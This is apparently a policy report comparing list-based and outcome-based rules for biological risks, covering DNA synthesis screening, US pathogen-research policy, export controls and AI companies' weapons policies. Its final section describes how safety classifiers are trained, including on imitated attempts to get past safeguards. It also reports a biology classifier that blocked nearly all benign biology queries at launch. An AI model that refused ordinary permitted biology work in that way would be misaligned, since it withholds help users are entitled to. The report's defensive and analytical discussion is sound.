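The 2023 guidance extended "of concern" to any sequence that contributes to pathogenicity or toxicity, even if it doesn't come from a listed agent. It also made more parties responsible. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, both customers and suppliers should verify anyone to whom they transfer a sequence of concern and record the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in the laboratory, should check sequences before the machine produces them.

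The new definition covers more than the old one but is harder to apply. A company needs experimental evidence to decide whether a gene contributes to disease, and two companies may interpret the same evidence differently. The wider definition shortens the wait for officials to act, but scientists still have to study a sequence before its dangers are clear.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

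In 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the government make federal funding conditional on using suppliers that screen orders. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that companies widely followed the voluntary guidance. It added that a funding rule would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded researchers made up a large share of US customers.

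The White House adopted the idea in April 2024. Under the resulting rule, recipients of federal funding for life sciences research had to buy from compliant suppliers, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers could qualify by attesting that they met the requirements. These included screening orders and customers, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI and keeping records, according to a forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*.

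The framework took effect on 29 April 2025, according to Rutgers University's guidance to its researchers. Six days later, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, by early August 2025. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, laboratories and suppliers had to plan around a framework that the government had promised to change.

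Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled biosecurity work at HHS. Those cuts may explain part of the delay, although the order gave the White House the leading role. The delay came despite support for the idea from both parties and much of the industry. By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

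### The national policy of November 2026

The new policy, NSTM-6, takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding will then have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain a list and an algorithm for determining which sequences are of concern, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains.

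Keeping both a list and an algorithm could make the screening system easier to update. The list clearly identifies known dangers, and the algorithm can also assess a sequence that isn't on the list, much as a drug law that describes a family of chemicals covers ones that nobody has made. NIST still has to write the standards that will determine how far the algorithm reaches beyond listed agents.

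The policy also changes who checks that screening works. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now verify the services that screen orders for suppliers, and will test both the services and the suppliers with simulated attempts to get past screening. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research training company CITI Program, adds that HHS and USDA will keep a public list of approved suppliers. Testing is more likely than self-attestation to reveal outdated reference data, because a supplier with old data could still have sincerely attested that it screened its orders.

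Benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An update to the screener should therefore reach every machine that relies on it, whereas reference data stored only in the machine would become outdated.

The penalties give institutions a reason to take the rule seriously. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for further funding. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

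The policy as a whole is due for review at least every four years. That could be too slow, given that part of the National Academies' March 2025 assessment of AI and biological design looked dated within six months. But NIST could presumably update the list and the algorithm more often.

Funding may be a tighter limit. NTI points out that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in the journal *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy. He welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. A separate bill, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year for related work at NIST from 2026 to 2030, according to the text on congress.wiki. The money would come out of funds authorised for NIST's laboratories, so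 the work might compete with other research there.

NSTM-6 covers only buyers who receive federal money. Mehta and Hopkins cite an expert's estimate that the federal government funds about 75 per cent of US life sciences research, which suggests the policy will reach most of it. Suppliers that serve both federal and private customers may screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. Suppliers with only private customers have little financial reason to pay for screening, and they compete on price with companies that do.

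### What Congress might add

Two bipartisan bills deal with screening across the market. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the Washington think tank AEI, the bill would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

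NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would issue binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years, twice as often as NSTM-6 requires. That schedule may slip, since the select agent list is also due for review every two years and its most recent review took nearly five. A deadline for finishing each review would probably help more than starting reviews more often.

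Congress could also make updating easier without setting an interval. ARI, an advocacy group, asks it in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) to write into law a process for continually updating the screening rules. Agencies could then respond to new threats without waiting for another act. A law would also make it harder for a new administration to discard the rules, as happened to the 2024 framework. But Congress would have to get the process roughly right in advance. Its 2004 law on smallpox, with the unclear 85 per cent threshold, shows the risk of putting a technical definition in the statute itself.

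The proposals have influential supporters, including companies that would have to comply. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in screening because a check at the DNA supplier can stop a harmful order even if a chatbot's safeguards fail. But the Congress considering the bills ends in early January 2027, and NTI is already aiming for enactment in the next one.

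Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027. They also expect US rules to influence suppliers abroad, because US customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. China has no national screening policy, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the IGSC.

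### AI-redesigned proteins

Adding entries to a database works best when the next dangerous order resembles something already in it. AI tools for designing proteins make that resemblance less certain. Citing research led by Microsoft scientists, Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies focused on list-based screening "may quickly become obsolete" as these tools improve.

In their 2025 *Science* paper, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether the screening tools used by DNA suppliers could recognise AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Some tools failed to detect them reliably. The team then helped develop and deploy updates that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to keep their original function.

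The result gives reason to hope that updates can keep screening current. The fix reached tools that suppliers were already using, without waiting for a government to amend a list. It came from researchers who looked for a weakness before anyone was known to have exploited it. But the test ran on computers, so it could not establish how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. Screening that works against one generation of design tools may also fail against the next.

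Nobody could enter every possible redesign of a protein in a database, so keeping up with AI tools partly means improving how software compares sequences. NIST therefore has good reason to maintain an algorithm as well as a list. A supplier with the latest data but an old program could still be out of date.

### Screening for what a sequence does

A more ambitious approach would screen sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. A tool that could predict a sequence's effect could reduce coverage gaps by flagging a redesigned toxin that has no close match in its reference data. It could also reduce over-blocking by clearing a harmless gene that comes from a listed pathogen.

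Function-based screening is still limited by how well a sequence's function can be predicted. In 2010 the National Research Council's committee judged that single proteins were the easiest thing to predict. If that is still true, function-based screening should work for individual toxins well before it works for whole viruses. A tool may be fairly good at recognising a toxic protein but unable to predict whether a set of unfamiliar genes would produce something that spreads between people.

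A mistaken flag normally leads only to questions for the customer, but it still costs money because it can take up an expert's time. Participants at a 2008 industry workshop were already complaining about the high rate of false alarms. In 2010, HHS rejected a request to flag every order above a set level of similarity to a dangerous organism, partly because of the extra work for experts. A function-based tool that often flagged harmless orders would have the same problem. Suppliers would have to hire more reviewers, delay legitimate research or approve flagged orders too readily.

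Mehta and Hopkins favour standards based on what a screening tool can detect. They report that NIST has been developing suitable benchmarks, with encouraging results. Such a standard would let companies improve their methods without waiting for officials to rewrite the rules. They argue that it would also work better than a fixed database against sequences designed to evade screening.

This seems right, but the benchmark would need updating too. A tool can score well on last year's examples and miss this year's. If NIST changed its tests only when the government reviewed the whole policy, the tests would fall out of date instead of the database. Regular adversarial testing would help if NIST has the staff to do it and the testers keep up with new design tools.

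Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose measuring success by whether 90 per cent of suppliers can correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. They also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, so a supplier could not meet all their goals by refusing every doubtful order.

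They also aim to keep enough uncertainty that someone with harmful intentions can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. The SecureDNA project, which the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, also protects its reference data. It encrypts both the customer's order and the database before comparing them, so the customer's design stays private and nobody can read the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The drawback of secrecy is that honest customers may learn that a sequence is of concern only when the supplier asks about their order.

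## What happens when rules describe outcomes instead of naming agents?

An outcome-based rule depends on what an activity could cause, whichever agent it uses. It can cover a pathogen that no list names, but the people who apply it often disagree about what it covers. US oversight of research on dangerous pathogens has moved towards such rules. A 2012 policy applied to 15 named agents, while a policy dated 20 July 2026 applies to any biological agent if the work could make it more dangerous and seriously harm society. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, used similar wording in 2025 to suspend about 40 projects. Some critics accused it of stopping harmless studies, and others of missing the dangerous ones.

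### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The US government issued the 2012 policy after a dispute over whether journals should publish two bird flu studies. It required federal agencies to check the research they funded for results that someone could misuse, and a 2014 policy gave universities matching duties. Both policies used three tests. The work had to involve one of 15 agents and toxins, such as the Ebola virus or the plague bacterium. It also had to fit one of seven kinds of experiment, such as one likely to make the agent spread more easily. Reviewers then judged whether someone could directly misapply the results to cause serious and widespread harm.

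Most biologists only had to apply the first test, checking whether their agent was among the 15 listed, which took a minute and no expertise. A tuberculosis laboratory could stop there because the tuberculosis bacterium was not on the list. Only the few projects that seemed most likely to need the slower, more demanding judgement had to go through it.

The list also never included a coronavirus. When officials became worried about experiments on the SARS and MERS viruses in 2014, they instead paused funding for "gain-of-function" research on those viruses and influenza. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* applies that term to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, which includes a great deal of ordinary biology.

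A 2017 framework let the funding resume if a panel at HHS vetted the riskiest experiments. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all proceed unchanged. After an experiment in Boston made headlines, Gillum and Vogel (2022) complained that the government reacts to each crisis without systematically learning from the last one.

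### The longer list of 2024

The government's biosecurity advisers began a full update in January 2020, but the pandemic interrupted them until early 2022. Many researchers thought the advisers' 2023 recommendations went too far and feared that the new rules would affect studies of common colds and herpesviruses, according to The Dispatch.

The White House adopted a narrower policy in May 2024. It still expanded the number of studies that needed special review, according to a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The first of the policy's two categories still relied on a list of agents, now much longer than 15, which the U.S. government printed as an appendix to its guidance. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and called for review by the funding department. COGR,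 an association of research institutions, told its members to expect that they would have to evaluate substantially more projects.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was in many ways much clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

NIH (2025) planned to apply the policy from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. The replacement was due on 2 September 2025 and came out more than ten months late.

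### The suspensions of 2025

The executive order also told agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by outcomes. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would not consider new awards for research meeting the definition, according to Britschgi. A second NIH notice on 18 June announced terminations and suspensions. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its staff until 25 June to report work that might qualify, using a self-assessment form named after the 2024 policy.

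In July, NIH suspended at least 40 projects. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group's *TAG statement on suspension of TB funding over White House gain-of-function fictions* (2025). NIH had flagged 12 of those under the part of the definition about making an agent resistant to treatment. The group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, replied that most of the projects used common techniques to find out how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

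The order also required that a project could have significant consequences for society. Most of the tuberculosis studies probably didn't meet that condition, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. NIH's own reviewers seem to have had the same doubt. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that the agency's deputy director overrode them and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had considered safe. The deputy director also flagged 172 other awards for possible suspension. In its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), the American Society for Microbiology protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests.

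Opponents of gain-of-function research disliked the selection too. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who strongly supported the order, told Britschgi that it should have stopped dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and avian flu viruses. He accused the NIH officials who oversaw virology of failing to report those projects.

Both complaints could be right, in which case NIH's use of the definition produced over-blocking and a coverage gap in a single decision. The wording was broad enough to cover the virology projects, but someone still had to recognise that and be willing to say so. A list naming the three groups of viruses would have made it easier to notice that those projects were missing, but it would not have settled everything. The 2014 pause did name the three groups, yet Britschgi reports that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan, and people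 still dispute whether that work counted as gain of function.

### What the July 2026 policy covers

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets two conditions. First, the work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
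- weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

The second condition is that the work could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

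The seven outcomes closely follow the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main change is the removal of the list, which the document describes as a move from a list-based to a "risk-based approach". A biological agent can now be any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, or damage equipment. Almost every microbiology laboratory works with something that fits this description, so the second condition has to exclude most harmless research.

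The policy also covers work that isn't banned but could potentially lead to one of the outcomes. The government can fund this work after a new federal review body has examined it. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", while a ban requires a "substantial risk". The policy gives no figure for either, so a scientist has to decide where a non-trivial chance becomes a substantial one.

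The scientist makes the first assessment and signs a statement about it. If the work might qualify, an institutional committee of at least five people with relevant expertise helps weigh its risks and benefits. The funding agency then checks the statement and sends work that may well qualify to the review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. The body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declared that their work did not qualify. Those audits could catch the sort of omission Ebright alleged in 2025. But the body only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides what to fund.

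A scientist whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and notify the authorities within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to the loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life sciences money. Institutions must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients who obtain money by false statements.

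### Where the policy still uses names

A footnote to the first outcome says that it includes creating mirror organisms, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The drafters probably added it because "enhancing" an agent's harmful consequences implies that the agent already exists, and nobody has made a mirror organism. An outcome-based rule can therefore benefit from a named example too. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against research on creating mirror organisms, and scientists disagreed about it.

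Most purely computational work is exempt from the policy. A team may develop software or even use it to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. The exemption spares thousands of projects that involve no lab work with microbes, but the risk assessment may come only after the design exists and somebody could have copied it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both AI and biology.

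The government still uses a list for foreign partners. The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries must name the countries, institutions and people that federally funded scientists may not work with abroad, and review the names at least once a year. A university can't be expected to work out whether a foreign institute has ties to a weapons programme. The government also expects this list to change faster than the rest of the policy, which is due for review every four years.

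The new policy does not change the select agent rules or US export controls. A laboratory that holds the plague bacterium must still register because the bacterium is listed by name, whatever the laboratory plans to do with it.

### The reception and the wait for guidance

NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the new framework a "paradigm shift" in Bhattacharya (2026), *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Lipsitch was much less positive than in 2024. He said the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which excerpts a report in *Science*. Lipsitch had campaigned for tighter control, so a dislike of regulation doesn't explain his objection.

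Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy seemed intended to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it could weaken responses to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes one health-care consultant who praised the emphasis on oversight and transparency, along with others who feared the loss of useful research.

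Experts called the executive order vague and overly broad the day after Trump signed it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The new policy still largely repeats the order's terms. It adds definitions, but several rely on other undefined words, such as "substantially".

Agencies were supposed to supply the details. They had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance for institutions, although another passage in the policy allows 180 days for agency guidance. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said earlier suspensions would continue until NIH set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of research rules with entries up to 16 November, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance.

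If NIH has still issued no guidance, the projects it suspended in July 2025 have been on hold for well over a year. By contrast, it published guidance on NSTM-6, the new DNA-screening policy, eight days after the policy's release. NSTM-6 is mostly about which suppliers researchers should use, which is probably much easier to explain than how to recognise a substantial risk.

### The case for lists

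Fair notice is the most important argument for a list. A person who faces punishment should be able to find out beforehand what the rule forbids. Someone who holds an unregistered select agent can usually discover the mistake by looking up the name on the label. A scientist under the 2026 policy could lose five years of funding for failing to recognise a result that a later reviewer considers dangerous. Advance review helps, but it is available only for proposals an agency is considering for funding, and only after someone has noticed the problem.

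The uncertainty also affects people who never break the rule. A cautious scientist may avoid a whole subject because the boundary is unclear, and a university's lawyers have good reason to encourage this. This over-blocking is even harder to measure than the suspensions were, because nobody can count the proposals scientists decide not to write.

Lists also make it easier for different people to reach the same decision. A description can fail at this, as it did in 2025 when experts and their own deputy director applied one definition to nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies and reached opposite conclusions. Universities may differ even more. Gillum and Vogel point out that there is no standard definition of a biosafety officer and no standard procedure for internal biosafety reviews, so the same project could pass at one university and be stopped at another. The White House must clear every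 agency's implementation plan, which should help agencies agree, but it can't supervise every committee.

A customs officer has minutes to decide whether to clear a shipment and may have no scientific training. The officer can compare a declaration with a name or a code, but can't assess what an unfamiliar microbe might do after an experiment. Small laboratories have a similar difficulty. A large medical school can probably find five suitable experts with no conflict of interest, but a small college may have only two people who understand the work, and one of them is running the project.

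States also find it easier to agree on names than on judgements. The Australia Group's members can require licences for the same listed pathogens without agreeing on what makes a pathogen dangerous. A list lets inspectors show a breach without proving intent, as the chemical weapons schedules do. The 2026 policy bars risky research in countries whose oversight falls short of American standards, but the head of a US funding agency decides which countries those are. Other governments have no particular reason to accept that decision.

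These are strong reasons for keeping lists, but they all assume that someone keeps the list reasonably accurate. Between 2003 and 2012, it was perfectly clear that the SARS coronavirus was not a select agent, but that clarity did nothing to protect the public. It can also be unclear what a name covers, as the rulings on altered strains of Junín virus showed. Still, those disputes concern a few strains, while a dispute over the word "substantial" can affect an entire field.

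### Catch-all export controls

Export law keeps the list but adds catch-all controls for goods that are not on it. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or the government has told it, that the buyer intends to use the item for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. These controls apply to trade the same idea as the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, which makes a weapon illegal because of its purpose.

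A company can normally export an industrial pump without a licence if the pump is on no export list. Under the European Union's 2021 export regulation, the company needs a licence if the authorities inform it that the pump may be intended for a weapons programme. If the company learns this itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the duty to notify to companies that only have grounds for suspicion.

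US rules similarly require a licence when an exporter knows that an item will go into chemical or biological weapons. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to look at the facts. Otherwise companies could avoid the requirement by asking no questions. An exporter doesn't have to investigate every customer, but it can't ignore an obvious warning, such as a buyer with no plausible use for the product.

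The power to inform a company matters because governments often know more than exporters. An intelligence agency may have linked a buyer to a weapons programme, while the company sees only an order and a delivery address. A letter from the authorities gives the company clear notice and leaves the judgement to the people who hold the evidence. The authorities can send it as soon as they have grounds for concern, without waiting for dozens of states to agree on a new list entry.

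Catch-all controls also have weaknesses. Few EU member states took up the similar clause on drug precursors. A dishonest buyer will lie about the intended use, and a small exporter may miss a warning that a large company's compliance department would catch. With a catch-all but no list, inspectors would have little to check until they had evidence about a particular buyer.

The catch-all also depends on what the buyer intends, so it doesn't cover a well-meaning scientist who creates something dangerous by accident. The 2026 research policy covers both work meant to produce a harmful outcome and work that carries a substantial risk of one.

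### Who has to judge

Someone has to make a difficult judgement under every one of these rules. They differ in who makes it and when.

| Form of rule | What it does well | Who bears the burden of judgement | Who suffers most from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of named agents | Gives clear notice and consistent decisions | Officials, before anyone acts | The public, if the list omits a danger |
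| Outcome-based rule | Covers new agents and new kinds of work | The scientist first, then reviewers | Researchers, if reviewers read it broadly |
| List with a catch-all | Keeps clear notice and reaches unlisted goods | Officials for the list, then whoever learns of the intended use | Exporters who miss a warning, and the public if nobody learns of the use |

An outcome-based rule seems to work best for deciding which projects deserve a closer look, because a mistaken request for more information delays a scientist by some weeks, whereas a mistaken ban can end a project. The 2026 policy uses nearly the same seven outcomes for review and for bans, and separates the two only by whether the risk is possible or substantial. Listing examples that everyone agrees are covered, and others that everyone agrees are not, would make the rule clearer to scientists without limiting it to known agents.

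NIH may be moving towards a mixture of this kind in a separate proposal on laboratory safety. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending NIH's biosafety rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards. The table that sorts organisms into risk groups, now an appendix to the NIH guidelines, would move to the supporting material. Scientists could still look up an organism there, and NIH could presumably update the table without reopening the whole policy. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in mid-November.

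## How do AI companies define and revise their chemical and biological categories?

AI companies' published rules on chemical and biological weapons name almost no agents. Their usage policies describe forbidden activities, and their safety frameworks set thresholds for how much a model could help someone build a weapon. The rules companies write for their classifiers have more effect on whether a particular question gets an answer, but companies publish these rules less fully. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed record of its changes. It rewrote the rules for one biology classifier within two months of launching the model, but has changed its main usage policy only twice since mid-2024.

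### What the usage policies forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids using Claude to design, make, acquire, test or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or their precursors. Another clause covers modifying, designing or testing a biological or chemical agent to change how lethal, transmissible, virulent or persistent it is, or how well it resists detection or treatment. The policy does not name any specific pathogen or chemical.

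Anthropic's clause on modifying agents resembles the outcomes in the US research policy of July 2026. The clause covers work that would "adjust or optimize" virulence, which, read literally, includes weakening a virus to make a vaccine. It lacks the US policy's second condition, serious harm to society, but it appears under a heading about weapons, and the company's staff probably read it as a rule about weapons.

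Anthropic's policy relies on official lists indirectly, by banning illegally producing or selling "controlled or regulated substances" and getting around export controls on weapons. When a government schedules a new drug, the ban covers it in that country without any edit by Anthropic. But this part of the policy also falls behind when the government does, because a substance isn't controlled until it is listed. The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI similarly bans instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances.

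Meta refers to official rules more directly. The acceptable use policy for its downloadable Llama models prohibits activities subject to the US arms export regulations, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 or the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997. The export regulations list specific items, while the 1997 act adopts the treaty's general purpose criterion, so the policy includes both a list and a catch-all. The policy is hard to enforce because people can run a downloaded model on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they ask.

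OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, contain a short rule against developing, procuring or using weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones.

### What the safety frameworks measure

Unlike a usage policy, which governs customers, a safety framework governs the company itself. It sets out when a model has become capable enough to need stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

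AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model meets it if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating "known biological or chemical threats", compared with what they could have done with 2021 tools. The fixed date is sensible because if OpenAI compared each new model with whatever people already had, each might seem to add only a little.

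The word "known" excludes new threats, which fall under the Critical threshold instead. A model reaches that threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human intervention. OpenAI's example of such danger is a new agent comparable to those in CDC's top class of bioterrorism agents. OpenAI therefore uses an official list to gauge severity, but a threat does not have to be on the list to count.

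AI Lab Watch complains that the High threshold is vague about what share of novices a model must enable to create a threat. It could be one in ten thousand or all of them. OpenAI's staff have to decide this themselves, much as scientists must decide what counts as a "substantial risk" under the US research policy.

Google DeepMind and Meta also avoid naming agents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, uses as its criterion whether a model would give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 starts from outcomes the company wants to prevent, including people with low or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons and experts developing biological weapons at least as bad as known ones.

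Anthropic defines the gravest weapons risks differently across its documents. According to its *Voluntary commitments*, the thresholds in its scaling policy currently cover the production of chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers all four, while its June 2026 proposal to governments covered only biological weapons.

### A shared taxonomy for testing

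MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, wrote a taxonomy of hazards so that testers could grade different companies' chatbots against the same definitions. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) describes a trial version with 13 categories, seven of which had tests. Version 1.0 has 12 categories and more than 24,000 test prompts, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. Half the prompts are private, so that developers can't simply train their models to pass.

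The weapons category, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Indiscriminate Weapons (CBRNE)*, lets a chatbot give information about such weapons but not "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation. Because it classifies responses by what they would do, and names nerve gas and anthrax only as examples, a grader can apply it to an agent it doesn't mention. The grader still has to judge where describing a weapon becomes enabling someone to make one. Software companies have built the taxonomy into their own products. Akka's *Hazard reference*, for instance, uses version 1.1 as its main set of labels for safety tests.

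| Text | Names agents? | Refers to official lists or laws? | What sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | No | Indirectly, through controlled substances and export controls | Activities |
| Meta's policy for Llama models | No | Yes, export regulations and two weapons laws | Activities |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | No | CDC's top class of agents, as a yardstick | Capability |
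| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | No | No | Capability |
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | No | No | Outcomes and capability |
| MLCommons taxonomy | As examples | No | Effect of the response |

These definitions should go out of date more slowly than a list of names, but they are too general to settle most real requests. For example, none of these texts makes clear how much detail a chatbot should give a biology student who asks how a virus enters a cell.

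### How a written category becomes a classifier

Anthropic's method for filling in the detail is the Constitutional Classifier, which Sharma and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. The "constitution" here is a set of plain-language rules about which content in a subject is allowed and which is restricted. It is separate from the better-known constitution that describes Claude's character. Developers turn the rules into a working classifier in several steps:

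1. Staff write descriptions of the allowed and restricted content.
2. A language model uses those descriptions to generate large numbers of example requests and answers on both sides of the line.
3. Automated tools vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and imitating known attempts to get past safeguards.
4. Developers train one classifier to read users' requests and another to read the model's answers as it produces them, so that the system can stop an answer partway through.
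5. They run the classifiers on harmless requests to see how many they block by mistake.

The allowed examples matter as much as the restricted ones, because a classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry would probably classify all chemistry as dangerous.

A successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), changed the arrangement so that one classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A much cheaper check based on the model's internal activity examines all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. This reduced computing costs about fortyfold, but it probably makes revisions slightly more work, since the cheaper check must also be retrained for any new boundary.

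When a company revises a classifier's constitution, it has to produce new examples and retrain the classifier. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 for Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and took advice from experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

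Anthropic reported on 7 August that the change had cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent in its testing. If so, at least that share of the requests blocked under the old rules were ones it was willing to allow two months later. These included questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) reported that the over-blocking had by then become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

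Anthropic knew this would happen, but argued that holding the model back until the classifier was more precise would have delayed it by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but the new classifier still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a deliberate safety margin. It also blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use. The next version, announced in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, kept the restriction on life sciences research.

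The announcement also gives some idea of what users lose through that restriction. A version of the same model with looser safeguards designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, a first step in developing many medicines. Nearly half of its designs across 12 targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 per cent. General users of Fable 5.1 who ask for such work get a less capable model.

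### From a government list to a nuclear classifier

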